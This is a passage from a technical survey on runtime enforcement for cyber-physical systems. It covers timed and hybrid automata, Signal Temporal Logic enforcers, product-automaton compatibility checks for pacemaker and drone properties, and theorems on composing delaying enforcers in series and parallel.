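### Signals with numeric values

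A valued discrete timed automaton also has numeric inputs and outputs, and internal variables that transitions can update. Its guards can test any of these. Wu and colleagues use such automata to protect a simulated three-tank water treatment plant from an attacker who can falsify sensor readings and controller commands.

One policy forbids the controller from requesting more water for the second tank when the tank is full (level 20 or above). The guard of the violating transition is therefore "request = 1 and level ≥ 20". The policy also rules out readings below 0 or above the sensor's maximum.

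In tick 2 of the test, the sensor reports −81 and the controller requests water. The enforcer changes the reading to 20 before the controller receives it, then cancels the request because a full tank must not receive more water. It also replaces the next two readings, 372 and −33, with 20. In tick 5 the sensor reports 12, which the enforcer leaves unchanged.

Making the smallest change to the reading would have been dangerous in tick 2. The nearest valid level to −81 is 0, an empty tank, for which the policy would permit the request. Wu and colleagues chose the full level because an overflow is worse than an interruption in treatment. A range check doesn't catch false readings within the valid range, so an attacker who reports 12 for a full tank would pass it.

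Another policy combines a clock with a numeric guard to stop an attacker from wearing out a pump by switching it on and off. Once the pump starts, it must run for at least 5 ticks unless its tank is empty. In the test, the pump starts in tick 6 and the controller tries to stop it in tick 7. The enforcer keeps it running through tick 9 and lets it stop in tick 10, when the level reaches 0. Without the exception for an empty tank, this policy would conflict with another that forbids running the pump dry. Wu and colleagues resolved this conflict by hand when they wrote the automaton.

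They compile each policy into its own enforcer and leave the designer to combine the enforcers. They name this as a key limitation, since the method does not guarantee that the combined enforcers will satisfy every policy.

The enforcers increased running time by 0.27% to 1.37% over 100,000 ticks, averaged over 10 trials. These percentages are much lower than those Pinisetty and colleagues measured for untimed enforcers, mainly because the baseline includes the whole simulated plant. The absolute increase was 0.1 to 0.6 microseconds per tick, similar to the earlier results. The policy that edits both the level and the request added the most time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to state-space explosion, but the policy's automaton has the same three locations as the automaton of a faster policy for the same tank, so the extra work of checking and replacing inputs is a likelier cause.

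Enforceability becomes harder to check. The plant's policies only compare signals with fixed thresholds, so a tool can divide the values into a few ranges. But the definition allows any computable guards and updates of internal variables. An automaton with two unbounded counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can find every dead end in this general class. Designers can make an automatic check feasible by keeping variables bounded and guards simple.

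### Continuous signals and minimal modification

Signal Temporal Logic describes signals that have a value at every instant. Its basic statements are comparisons such as v ≤ 30, and its operators attach time intervals to them. For example, the formula (v ≤ 30) U[5,10] (v = 0), where U means "until", requires a vehicle to stop at some moment between seconds 5 and 10 and to keep its speed at or below 30 until then.

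Su and colleagues build an enforcer that changes the values of a signal without delaying it. Besides soundness and the weaker form of transparency, they require minimal modification. They measure the size of a modification by its largest deviation at any instant, so for an original signal **x** the enforcer should return the signal **o** that minimizes

maxₜ ‖**x**(t) − **o**(t)‖

among all signals of the same length that satisfy the formula.

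The enforcer first reduces the signal to a sequence of events. It records an event whenever a comparison becomes true or false, and also at time 0 and at the endpoints of the formula's intervals. No comparison changes its truth value between two events, so one decision covers the whole stretch. A timed transducer (an automaton with clocks that produces an output on each transition) then reads the events and outputs either "no change" or the comparison that the signal has to satisfy. If it outputs a comparison, the enforcer solves an optimization problem to find the nearest value that satisfies it.

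Su and colleagues illustrate this with p₁ U[4,5] p₂, where p₁ is x₁ ≥ 0.7 and p₂ is x₂ ≥ 0.5. From time 0 to 0.5, x₁ is too low, so the enforcer raises it to 0.7. It does the same from 2.2 to 3.2, and again from 4.5. At 4.7, p₂ becomes true by itself while the enforcer is still correcting x₁, which satisfies the formula. If p₂ had remained false until time 5, the enforcer would have raised x₂ then.

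Waiting until the deadline respects transparency but conflicts with minimal modification. Suppose that a vehicle slows to a speed of 2 at second 6, never stops, and is traveling at 25 at the deadline, second 10. The enforcer then changes 25 to 0, although changing 2 to 0 at second 6 would have been a much smaller edit. At second 6, however, the enforcer could not determine whether the vehicle would stop in time, and if the vehicle had stopped at second 8, transparency would have forbidden the earlier edit. Therefore, no enforcer that acts immediately can meet both requirements for every signal. Su and colleagues state in a theorem that their enforcer meets both, but their optimization minimizes the change only at the current instant.

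For several requirements, Su and colleagues join the formulas and build the product of their transducers, which runs them side by side and combines the corrections they require. The method does not use reachability analysis, which would search through possible future states. This is a serious weakness for conjunctions, although Su and colleagues present it as an advantage. Suppose that x must reach at least 2 at some time between seconds 1 and 10, and must stay at or below 1 from second 5 to second 10. If x is always 0, the transducer for the first requirement requires no change until second 10. By then the second requirement rules out the correction, so the optimization problem has no solution, even though the enforcer could have satisfied both requirements by raising x before second 5.

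Baird and Coogan's *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* presents a mechanism that changes the control input as little as possible at each time step while ensuring that later inputs can still satisfy the specification.

Su and colleagues' own conjunction avoids the problem because its parts concern different signals. It requires a vehicle's wheels and motor each to stay at or below 30 and to reach 0 between seconds 5 and 10, so correcting one never affects the other. They also tested the stopping rule above and a rule that limits a battery's charging current unless its voltage has reached 4.2 volts. Their Python prototype took 0.08 to 0.34 milliseconds to process a whole signal with 2 to 20 violations. The time follows the number of events more closely than the number of violations, at roughly 5 to 12 microseconds per event, although they describe it as growing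 linearly with violations.

The edited signals satisfy the formulas, but a physical vehicle cannot drop from 25 to 0 instantly, even if v is a command rather than a reading. A guarantee about the vehicle itself requires a model of how it moves.

### Physical motion between ticks

Sarwar and colleagues include such a model in the property. They write it as a hybrid automaton, in which each location has differential equations for the continuous variables and an invariant that must hold while the system stays there. In their cruise-control example, the variables are the car's speed, acceleration and distance to the car in front. The locations correspond to driving modes such as accelerating, cruising and decelerating.

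The controller issues one command per second, but the enforcer also computes the car's motion between ticks. At second 1, the controller orders acceleration at a distance of 98.9 meters. The automaton permits acceleration only above 100 meters, so the enforcer delays the command until second 1.29. At second 5.22 the distance falls below 100 meters again, and the enforcer inserts a command to cruise. At second 10.67 it falls below 70 meters, and the enforcer inserts a command to decelerate. When the car cruises at 19.4 meters per second, it gets about 5.5 meters closer to the one in front every second, so an enforcer that could act only at ticks might react up to 5.5 meters too late.

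The enforcer still releases an event in every tick, but it can postpone a command by releasing a "stutter" instead, which signals the car to continue as before. Unlike an enforcer that buffers a whole stream, it stores only one postponed command, and a newly postponed command replaces the old one. Sarwar and colleagues therefore relax instantaneity to require at least as many output events as input events, instead of exactly as many.

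Their enforceability condition requires every acceptable state to have an action that leads to another acceptable state. As written, it rules out nothing, because every location has a stutter transition that leaves the state unchanged. For example, a car 11 meters behind another and closing fast is still in an acceptable state. Stuttering keeps it there for an instant, but no command can prevent the violation that follows. A useful condition would have to account for how the state evolves after the action.

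In the example, the designers provide this foresight through the distance thresholds. They derive these from a formula for the highest safe speed at distance d,

V_safe = √(V_f² + 2K(d − S_d)),

where V_f is the front car's speed, K the braking rate and S_d the minimum distance. With their values of 13.9 meters per second, 6 meters per second squared and 10 meters, the safe speed at 79 meters is about 32 meters per second. The car was traveling at 19.4 when the enforcer suppressed an acceleration command at that distance. As with a pruned property, the enforcer is transparent only for the stricter automaton.

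The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, which is negligible for a one-second tick but thousands of times longer than a typical synchronous enforcer takes. Sarwar and colleagues restrict the method to classes of hybrid automata for which algorithms can solve the necessary reachability problems. They treat one automaton at a time, so a designer with several requirements has to express them all in a single automaton.

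### Choosing a formalism

A designer should normally choose the simplest formalism that can express the requirement, because simpler ones allow stronger checks before the system runs. If the system can tolerate delay, timed automata with real-valued clocks are an option. The enforcers in *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* delay events to meet timing constraints and suppress an event when no delay would satisfy them.

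| Requirement | Formalism | What the enforcer may edit | Delay | Several requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which on/off signals may occur together or in what order | Safety automaton | Inputs and outputs | No | Combined automaton or separate enforcers |
| Deadlines and minimum gaps in ticks | Discrete timed automaton | Inputs and outputs | No | Combined automaton or separate enforcers |
| Limits on numeric signals, with or without deadlines | Valued discrete timed automaton | Inputs and outputs | No | One enforcer per policy in Wu and colleagues' tool |
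| Values of a continuous signal within a time window | Signal Temporal Logic | Signal values | No | One joined formula |
| Limits that depend on physical motion between ticks | Hybrid automaton | Output commands | Yes, one command at a time | One automaton, written by the designer |
| Real-time gaps between events that can wait | Timed automaton with real-valued clocks | Timing of events, or their removal | Yes | Depends on whether the delaying enforcers compose |

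## Joining the properties and checking that they are compatible

The monolithic enforcer is built from the combined automaton of all the properties, and it is the baseline for judging any scheme that keeps the enforcers separate. Combining the automata also shows whether the properties can all hold at once, which is often hard to see from the individual automata.

### The product automaton

The product automaton runs all the automata at once. Each of its states is a list (q₁, …, qₙ) with one state from each property, and it starts with every property in its initial state. On an event (x, y), each qᵢ moves as it would in its own automaton, and signals that don't appear in a property don't affect its state. If any property reaches its violation state, the product moves to a single violation state qᵥ. The product therefore accepts a sequence exactly when every property accepts it.

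The pruning algorithm and the enforcement loop of Pinisetty and colleagues then work unchanged. The resulting enforcer chooses each edit from the values compatible with all the properties, so it never corrects a violation of one property by violating another.

Pruning is necessary even if the designer has already checked each property, because the product can have dead ends that none of the original automata has. Two made-up properties of an output R show how this happens:

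- Hold: once R is 1, it stays 1.
- Limit: R is never 1 in three consecutive ticks.

Hold and Limit are each enforceable alone, because an enforcer for Hold can always release 1 and an enforcer for Limit can always release 0. Hold has two non-violating states and Limit has three, but only three of their six combinations are reachable.

| Product state | If R = 0 | If R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀: R has never been 1 | stay in s₀ | go to s₁ |
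| s₁: R has been 1 for one tick | violates Hold | go to s₂ |
| s₂: R has been 1 for two ticks | violates Hold | violates Limit |

State s₂ is a dead end, so the algorithm merges it with qᵥ. Both events from s₁ then lead to qᵥ, so the algorithm merges s₁ too. Only s₀ remains, with R = 0 as its only acceptable output. The enforceable part of the conjunction is "R is always 0".

If the program emits R = 1 in the first tick, two separate enforcers would both accept it, because it violates neither property. In the second tick, Hold requires 1 and Limit still permits it. In the third, Hold requires 1 but Limit requires 0, so no value of R satisfies both. The monolithic enforcer avoids this conflict by changing the first 1 to 0.

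Sometimes no joint enforcer remains after pruning. Suppose a third property requires R to be 1 in the first tick. From s₀, the output 0 now violates the new property and the output 1 leads to a pruned state, so the algorithm returns "NONE". Any two of the three properties still have a joint enforcer, after pruning if necessary, so checking properties in pairs is not enough to show that all three are compatible.

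Properties are compatible if every reachable state of their product has an acceptable event, in which case pruning removes nothing. If pruning does remove something, the designer should check what is left before deploying the enforcer. For Hold and Limit, what is left keeps R permanently off, which the designer probably did not intend.

### How large the product becomes

Joining ten properties whose automata have three non-violating states each can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, whereas the separate automata have 30 in total. If one of the three states were the violation state, the maximum would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, plus one shared violation state.

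The product of the five pacemaker properties has the maximum number of states. P1 has one non-violating state and P2 to P5 have two each, which gives 16 combinations. Adding the violation state gives the 17 states that Roop reports. Without P5, the product has 9 states and 84 transitions, and the model checker verified it in 0.06 seconds, compared with 12.6 seconds for all five properties.

Those counts leave out the clock values, which are needed for pruning. If each of the four clocks in the pacemaker product needs 101 values (0 to 99, and "100 or more"), there are up to 1.7 billion combinations. Most can never occur, because the clocks of P3, P4 and P5 always agree. A tool should therefore start from the initial state and add only the states reachable from it.

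Designers can also divide the properties into groups that share no signals. Such groups cannot conflict with each other, so designers only need to build a product for each group. If ten three-state properties form five unrelated pairs, the five products have at most 45 non-violating states in total.

A desktop computer can easily search 59,049 states once, before the system runs. But twenty such properties could produce 3.5 billion states, and the finished enforcer may have to fit on a small chip. *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Panda, Baird and colleagues, 2023) and *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems* (Baird, Panda and colleagues, 2024) both propose compositional schemes to avoid this growth.

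### Dead ends that separate enforcers miss

A method that never builds the product avoids this work, but it cannot by itself detect a dead end like s₂. Even comparing the allowed sets in every tick would reveal the conflict too late. For Hold and Limit, the sets share a value in the first two ticks and have none in common only in the third. Anyone who uses such a method must assume that the properties are compatible or show it some other way.

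*Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) observes that a single enforcer is easy to design but the effect of several may be hard to predict, and that existing ways of resolving interference rely on priorities and heuristics. A priority rule would resolve the conflict between Hold and Limit in the third tick, but only by violating one of them.

*Limiting Run-time Behavior to Improve the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Moreno, 2019) demonstrated the same problem with two small drones that people flew with game controllers. One enforcer kept a drone inside a virtual fence, and another kept the drones a minimum distance apart. Each worked when used alone. The combined enforcer allowed only commands that both classified as safe, and when there were none, it followed the higher-priority enforcer.

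When one drone approached the other, the separation enforcer pushed the second drone away until it reached the fence. If the fence had priority, the drone stopped there and the two came too close. If separation had priority, the drone crossed the fence.

Andersson and colleagues look ahead for the fence and for separation individually. For each property, they define a state as enforceable if some command leads to another enforceable state, which rules out dead ends much as pruning does. But a drone near the fence with another drone approaching can be in an enforceable state for each property and still have no command that satisfies both.

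*Formal Methods of Assurance for CPS* (de Niz, 2019) also describes a version that chooses the command with the highest total utility. This version doesn't remove the problem, because when no command is safe for both enforcers, it chooses among those that are safe for the first.

If the product is too large for the running system but small enough to check offline, a designer can build and prune it once, then add the resulting constraint as another property. For Hold and Limit, this property would be "R is always 0". The running system could then keep its enforcers separate without reaching s₂.

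### A compatibility check without the product

When even an offline product is too large, a simpler condition can sometimes establish compatibility. It follows from the definitions by a short argument and is not a published theorem. The designer looks for one fixed input xₛ and one fixed output yₛ that meet two requirements for every property and every non-violating state q of its automaton:

1. The input xₛ is in the allowed set of q.
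2. For every input x in the allowed set of q, the event (x, yₛ) does not lead to qᵥ.

In any combination of non-violating states, every property allows xₛ by the first requirement and then accepts yₛ by the second. The event (xₛ, yₛ) therefore leads to another non-violating combination. No state of the product is a dead end, so the conjunction is enforceable without pruning.

The conjunction is enforceable if every property accepts the event (xₛ, yₛ) in every non-violating state. The second requirement is stronger because separate enforcers also need a common output after other inputs. It excludes, for example, a pair of properties where one requires R whenever B occurs and the other forbids R whenever B occurs. Both accept the event with neither signal, so their conjunction is enforceable, and a monolithic enforcer would remove B from the input. But each separate enforcer would let B through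 because its own property has an acceptable output for it, and no output would then satisfy both properties.

The check examines each property by itself, so ten properties with three states each require checking 30 states. To add a property, the designer only has to test it against the existing xₛ and yₛ. That would suit the systems Panda and colleagues have in mind, which receive new security policies as new attacks emerge.

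The condition also suggests a simple rule for editing. If every enforcer replaces bad outputs with yₛ, one enforcer's correction cannot violate another's property. In the earlier example, where D is forbidden both with and without C, yₛ would be "neither C nor D". This edit is larger than necessary, because the program could have kept C.

A failed check does not prove that properties conflict. For example, the property "R alternates between 0 and 1" is enforceable, but it fails the check because no fixed output is always acceptable. Hold and Limit also fail the check, and they do conflict. After R has been 1, Hold permits only 1, but after two ticks of 1, Limit permits only 0.

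If the inputs are measurements that the enforcer should not change, the designer needs a stricter condition. It drops xₛ and requires every property to accept yₛ with every possible input in every non-violating state.

### The pacemaker fails the check

For many machines, the obvious choice for yₛ is to switch all outputs off. In a pacemaker, P1 and P4 always permit this, but P2, P3 and P5 do not. Roop lists an attacker who switches off pacing among the threats that these properties counter.

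No other fixed output works either, because P2 sometimes requires VP and P4 sometimes forbids it. Whether these two requirements ever coincide depends on the limits, and a check that examines each property separately cannot determine it.

Suppose a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, AVI is 15 ticks and URI is 50. A ventricular event occurs in tick 0, and the atrium beats early, in tick 20. P2 requires a ventricular event by tick 35, but P4 forbids a pulse before tick 50. If the ventricle does not beat on its own, no output satisfies both properties. If an atrial beat can come one tick after a ventricular event, this conflict is impossible only when 1 + AVI ≥ URI.

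Roop's timing diagram also includes PVARP, a period after each ventricular event during which a pacemaker ignores atrial signals. P2 does not include this period. If it did, the requirement would become PVARP + AVI ≥ URI, which is easier to meet.

A bidirectional enforcer can report natural beats in both chambers and release no pulses. If P4 restricts only pulses, as it does in Roop's example trace, all five properties accept this event in every non-violating state, whatever the limits are. Their conjunction is then formally enforceable. But the patient would receive no pulse, and a model checker that looks only for violation states would not detect this.

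A useful product for the pacemaker must therefore leave the measured beats unchanged and require an acceptable output for each possible input. Pruning can then resolve some conflicts. For example, if someone sets AEI and LRI to the same value and the heart produces no beats of its own, P3 and P5 require an atrial and a ventricular pulse in the same tick, which P1 forbids. The pruned enforcer would pace one chamber at least a tick earlier. This analysis is practical because there are only five properties.

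### A drone can pass, depending on what the enforcer controls

If all of a drone's outputs are off, its motors stop and it falls. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niz, Andersson and Moreno instead use hovering as the default safe command. Their fence enforcer relied on a solver with no guaranteed maximum running time. When the solver took too long, another component sent the hover command, which kept the drone inside the fence.

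Hovering is therefore a plausible yₛ for the fence, if the designer first excludes states in which the drone is too close to the fence to stop in time. Hovering fails for separation if the enforcer controls only one drone, because the other can fly toward the hovering one. If the enforcer controls both drones, the output "both hover" satisfies the fence and separation properties in every state that leaves the drones enough room to stop.

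A new property can still invalidate this choice. For example, if each drone must land before its battery falls below 10%, hovering is no longer allowed close to that limit. A fixed command for both drones to land would satisfy the battery rule, but a drone directly above the other would descend onto it.

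## When enforcers that delay events can be composed

The earliest systematic results on composition concern enforcers that delay events. Such enforcers are unsuitable for a pacemaker, but their composition is easier to analyze because they never have to choose a replacement for a bad event. In 2016, Pinisetty and Tripakis studied connecting enforcers in series and in parallel. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that they proved neither connection is compositional for regular properties in general. A property is regular if a finite automaton can recognize the sequences that satisfy it. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2022), Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues found a parallel scheme that works for all regular properties.

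### What a delaying enforcer outputs

This theory does not separate inputs from outputs. An event is a single letter such as a or b, and a finite sequence of events is a word. The enforcer receives events one at a time from an emitter and passes them on to a receiver.

*Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues, 2016) describes an application that writes a file one character at a time. The file is valid if it consists of one or more of the letters a, b and c, followed by a single "!" or "?". When the application writes "abc!", the enforcer keeps the three letters in memory and saves all four characters once the "!" arrives.

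The enforcer keeps track of the word r, which it has already released, and the word h, which it is holding. When an event e arrives, it tests whether r · h · e satisfies the property φ. If so, it releases h · e and empties h. Otherwise, it adds e to h. It never inserts, drops or reorders events.

Such an enforcer E must be sound, monotonic and transparent. Monotonicity is defined as for a synchronous enforcer. Soundness allows the output to be empty even if the empty word violates φ. In the example, an empty file is invalid, but the enforcer must output nothing until the "!" arrives. Transparency requires E(σ) always to be a prefix of σ, and to equal σ whenever σ satisfies φ.

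Together, the requirements make E(σ) the longest prefix of σ that satisfies φ, or the empty word if no prefix does. Whenever the input received so far satisfies φ, transparency makes the enforcer release all of it, and monotonicity prevents the enforcer from taking it back later. The output is therefore at least as long as every prefix of σ that satisfies φ, and soundness requires a nonempty output to be one of those prefixes.

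Only one function correctly enforces φ₁ and φ₂ together, and it always outputs the longest prefix that satisfies both properties. A combination of two enforcers is therefore correct exactly when it always produces the same output.

Delaying enforcers also have no dead ends, because they can always wait. For example, no word satisfies both "the length is odd" and "the length is even", so the joint enforcer for these properties never releases an event, though it still meets all three requirements. Compatibility therefore affects whether the joint enforcer is useful, even though the composition theorems do not assume it. Shankar, Pinisetty and Jéron (2025) address such conflicts in *Property Grouping and Context-Aware Runtime Enforcement* by sorting properties by how critical and compatible they are, and enforcing each category with its own strategy.

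### Serial and parallel connections

In serial composition, the output of one enforcer is the input of the next. If E₁ comes first, the chain outputs E₂(E₁(σ)).

In parallel composition, each enforcer receives the original input, and an extra component combines their outputs. Pinisetty and colleagues define two ways to combine them. The common-prefix scheme, written ∥₁, releases the longest prefix that the two outputs share, which is the shorter output because both are prefixes of the same input. The agreement scheme, written ∥₂, releases a word only when both enforcers output that word, and otherwise leaves the combined output unchanged.

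The properties "the length is even" and "the length is a multiple of 3" show how the schemes differ. The table gives the number of events released after each new event.

| Events received | Even alone | Multiple of 3 alone | Chain: even first | Chain: multiple of 3 first | Common prefix | Agreement | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
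| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After four events, the enforcer for even length releases all four. If its output goes to the enforcer for multiples of 3, that enforcer releases three, which is odd. In the opposite order, the first enforcer releases three events and the second releases two, which is not a multiple of 3. The common-prefix scheme releases three events, the shorter of the two enforcers' separate outputs. The correct output is empty, since a length that satisfies both properties must be a multiple of 6.

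All the schemes agree again after six events, but by then the receiver in a faulty scheme has acted on two or three events that it should not have received yet.

### Prediction does not repair the chain

Building the second enforcer with knowledge of the first property might repair the chain. *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* provides a suitable enforcer, which uses a description ψ of the words the emitter can produce. The paper also requires urgency, which means the enforcer must release a word immediately if every continuation permitted by ψ will satisfy φ at some point. In the file example, suppose the application always writes exactly three letters and then "!". The enforcer can then save each letter as it arrives, because a valid ending is certain to follow.

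In a chain, the second enforcer receives only words that satisfy φ₁ (apart from the empty word), so φ₁ can serve as ψ. The first theorem in the 2022 paper shows that this makes no difference:

E_{φ₁▷φ₂}(E_φ₁(σ)) = E_φ₂(E_φ₁(σ)).

Here, E_{φ₁▷φ₂} is the enforcer for φ₂ that knows its input satisfies φ₁.

To see why, let w be the nonempty word that the second enforcer has received, and let τ be the part of w that it has released. It could release τ early only if every word in φ₁ that extends τ satisfies φ₂ at τ or at some later point. But w is itself a word in φ₁ that extends τ, so this point has already come. An ordinary enforcer for φ₂ would therefore have released at least as much. The predictive enforcer also releases everything that the ordinary one does, so their outputs are equal. (The printed proof by induction skips this argument, which it needs when the newest event makes the input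 satisfy φ₁ after a prefix that did not.)

The chain in the table failed because it released events too soon, and prediction can only make an enforcer release them sooner. Once the enforcer for multiples of 3 has received three events, it must release them to be transparent, whether or not it uses the fact that its input will have even length. The predictive version would also be less modular, because building it requires both properties.

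The theorem covers only knowledge of φ₁, and knowledge of the program itself can still help. For example, a rule may say that an acknowledgment must follow every request. If an enforcer holds back a request until the acknowledgment arrives, the system deadlocks, because the server can't acknowledge a request it never receives. If the server is known to always acknowledge requests, the enforcer can release them immediately.

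### Agreement works for every regular property

The second theorem establishes that the agreement scheme is compositional for any two regular properties:

(E_φ₁ ∥₂ E_φ₂)(σ) = E_{φ₁∩φ₂}(σ).

The proof covers three cases after a new event extends the input to σ. If σ satisfies both properties, both enforcers output all of σ, so the combination releases σ. If σ satisfies only one property, the enforcer for that property outputs σ and the other outputs something shorter. Their outputs differ, so the combined output does not change. If σ satisfies neither property, neither enforcer releases anything new, so the combined output does not change either. The monolithic enforcer produces the same output in every case.

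The scheme has to store its earlier output. After nine events in the length example, one enforcer outputs eight events and the other outputs nine. The combination keeps the six events it released earlier, whereas the common-prefix scheme would now release eight.

An implementer can run the automata side by side and check their states instead of comparing whole words, because the combination releases new output exactly when all the automata accept the current input. This goes through the same states as the product automaton would, without storing the product, but the implementation must update one state per property for each event instead of a single state.

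Pinisetty and colleagues implemented their framework and compared its performance with that of monolithic enforcers. They found that each approach had advantages and drawbacks, consistent with this trade-off between memory and time.

The agreement scheme can need more memory than the enforcers it combines. An enforcer for even length holds at most one event, and an enforcer for multiples of 3 holds at most two. Their combination must hold up to five, because it releases events in groups of six. The component that combines the outputs therefore needs its own buffer.

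The theorem also extends to more than two properties. The combination of E_φ₁ and E_φ₂ equals the enforcer for φ₁ ∩ φ₂, so an engineer can combine it with further enforcers in the same way.

### When a chain is enough

A chain is simpler to install, because it needs no extra component to split the input and compare the outputs. It also works for many common properties if the enforcers are in the right order.

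The order of the enforcers matters for the properties "the word contains no b" and "the length is even" when the input is aaab. If the enforcer for "no b" comes first, it releases aaa, and the enforcer for even length reduces this to aa, which is the correct output. In the opposite order, the enforcer for even length passes all four events, and the enforcer for "no b" then cuts off the last one, leaving aaa, which has odd length.

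"No b" is a safety property, so every prefix of a word that satisfies it also satisfies it. The third theorem generalizes the example: if φ₁ is a safety property and φ₂ is any regular property, then

E_φ₂(E_φ₁(σ)) = E_{φ₁∩φ₂}(σ).

The safety enforcer cuts the input word just before it first violates φ₁. Every prefix of the resulting word also satisfies φ₁, and the next enforcer outputs the longest one that satisfies φ₂. This output is therefore the longest prefix of the original input that satisfies both properties.

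In the file example, the wrong order can save an invalid file. Suppose a second rule limits files to three characters and the application writes "abc!". If the length limit comes first, the format enforcer receives only "abc", waits for an ending, and saves nothing. If the format enforcer comes first, it passes on the complete file, and the length limit then cuts off the ending, leaving the invalid file "abc" on the disk.

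For two safety properties, the third theorem applies in both directions, so the enforcers can be composed in either order. By the fourth theorem, the common-prefix scheme also works. It outputs the shorter of two prefixes, one satisfying φ₁ and the other φ₂. This shorter prefix satisfies one property by construction, and it satisfies the other because it is a prefix of a word that satisfies that property.

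The fifth theorem covers two co-safety properties, which stay satisfied once satisfied. Both serial orders and the common-prefix scheme are correct for them. An enforcer for a co-safety property outputs nothing until the property holds, and then outputs the entire input. Suppose the properties are "the word contains an a" and "the word contains a b", and the input is cacb. The enforcer for the first property releases ca after two events and passes everything that follows. The enforcer for the second releases the entire word at the fourth event and nothing before it. A chain in either order also outputs nothing until the fourth event. The same is true of the common-prefix scheme, because the shorter output is empty until then.

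The same reasoning shows that a co-safety enforcer can also come last in a chain, whatever regular property comes before it, though this result is not among the five theorems. If the preceding enforcer outputs w, the co-safety enforcer releases either all of w or nothing, so it never cuts w down to a prefix that violates the preceding property. If it releases nothing, no prefix of w satisfies the co-safety property, so the empty output is correct.

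| Types of the two properties | Chain | Common prefix | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | Either order | Yes | Yes |
| Both co-safety | Either order | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and co-safety | Safety first | Not in general | Yes |
| Safety and another regular property | Safety first | Not in general | Yes |
| Co-safety and another regular property | Co-safety last | Not in general | Yes |
| Two regular properties of neither type | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

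The common-prefix scheme can fail even for one safety property and one co-safety property. Suppose the properties are "no b" and "at least three events", and the input is aab. The safety enforcer outputs aa and the co-safety enforcer outputs aab. Their common prefix, aa, has only two events, so it violates the co-safety property.

With many properties, an engineer can therefore put all the safety enforcers first and all the co-safety enforcers last. The chain is correct as long as at most one property is neither safety nor co-safety, and its enforcer goes in the middle. If there are several such properties, the agreement scheme can combine their enforcers into one.

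A property is a safety property if its automaton has no transition from a rejecting state to an accepting one, and a co-safety property if its automaton has no transition from an accepting state to a rejecting one. The automaton for even length has transitions in both directions, so even length is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

### Timed safety properties can fail in series

The result for safety properties does not extend to properties about when events happen. *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (Shankar and Pinisetty, 2023) models such properties as timed automata and shows that chains of enforcers for them are not always correct.

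A server example shows how a chain of enforcers can fail when they may delay events. One property requires requests to be at least 5 time units apart. Another forbids requests during maintenance, from time 9 up to but not including time 12. Requests arrive at times 4, 5 and 10.

| Connection | Release times | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap enforcer first | 4, 12, 14 | The last two requests are only 2 units apart |
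| Maintenance enforcer first | 4, 9, 14 | The second request falls during maintenance |
| One joint enforcer | 4, 12, 17 | None |

When the gap enforcer comes first, it releases the requests at times 4, 9 and 14. The maintenance enforcer then moves the second request from 9 to 12 but leaves the third at 14, which makes the gap between those two requests too short. In the opposite order, the maintenance enforcer releases the requests at 4, 5 and 12, and the gap enforcer then moves the second from 5 to 9.

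Both are safety properties, but the proof for untimed words does not apply because it assumes that every enforcer's output is a prefix of its input. Each event in a timed word has a time attached, so delaying an event changes the word.

Enforcers for some timed properties can be composed. If one rule requires gaps of at least 3 units between requests and another requires gaps of at least 5, chaining their enforcers in either order gives the same release times as a joint enforcer. Shankar and Pinisetty identify syntactic criteria for the timed automata that guarantee a correct chain for any set of safety properties that meets them. An engineer can therefore establish, without building the joint enforcer, that the chain will work.

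### Limited memory and dropped events

The theorems also assume that an enforcer can hold any number of events, which no real device can do. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* describes enforcers that can suppress events as well as delay them. An enforcer drops an event if accepting it would make the property impossible to satisfy. In one example, the enforcer receives eleven events. It releases the first, holds the next five, drops the seventh, holds three more, and releases nine events together when the last one arrives.

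When the memory is full, this enforcer discards as few events as possible, choosing ones whose removal doesn't change the state of the property's automaton. It also switches permanently from "nominal" to "degraded" mode to warn the user. For example, if an enforcer for the file format can hold only three characters and the application writes four letters followed by "!", the saved file will have a valid format but be missing one letter.

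Even the theorem about untimed safety properties fails if enforcers can drop events. Take the properties "no event occurs twice in a row" and "no c", and the input aca. The input satisfies the first property, so the enforcer for that property releases the whole word. If the enforcer for "no c" comes next, it drops the c and releases aa, which violates the first property. A delaying enforcer would have stopped before the c and released only a. Delaying enforcers only cut off the end of a word, so they never make separated events adjacent, as dropping the c does.

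The opposite order happens to work here, because the enforcer for repeated events then receives aa and drops the second a. *Bounded Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2025) studies such chains for regular, safety and co-safety properties when each enforcer has finite memory. Where the properties are not serially enforceable as they stand, the paper gives conditions on the automata under which certain groups of them become serially enforceable.

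### Why the safety theorems do not cover editing

A synchronous enforcer cannot cut a word short, so it replaces the bad event. The safety theorems depend on the fact that cutting a word short leaves a prefix. Replacing an event generally produces a word that is not a prefix of the original, and the definition of a safety property does not guarantee that the new word is acceptable.

In the earlier example, one property forbids C and D together and another forbids D without C. When the program emits both, one editing enforcer may remove C and the next may put it back. Two delaying enforcers in series would release nothing, which is correct.

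The parallel schemes do not work for synchronous enforcers either. If two synchronous enforcers replace the same event differently, the common prefix of their outputs stops growing at that tick, so the common-prefix scheme would release nothing more for the rest of the run. The agreement scheme would also release nothing more, because it waits for two identical words and these two can never become identical again. Any scheme for combining Pinisetty and colleagues' synchronous enforcers therefore has to resolve such disagreements before the tick ends.

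## Chaining synchronous enforcers in series

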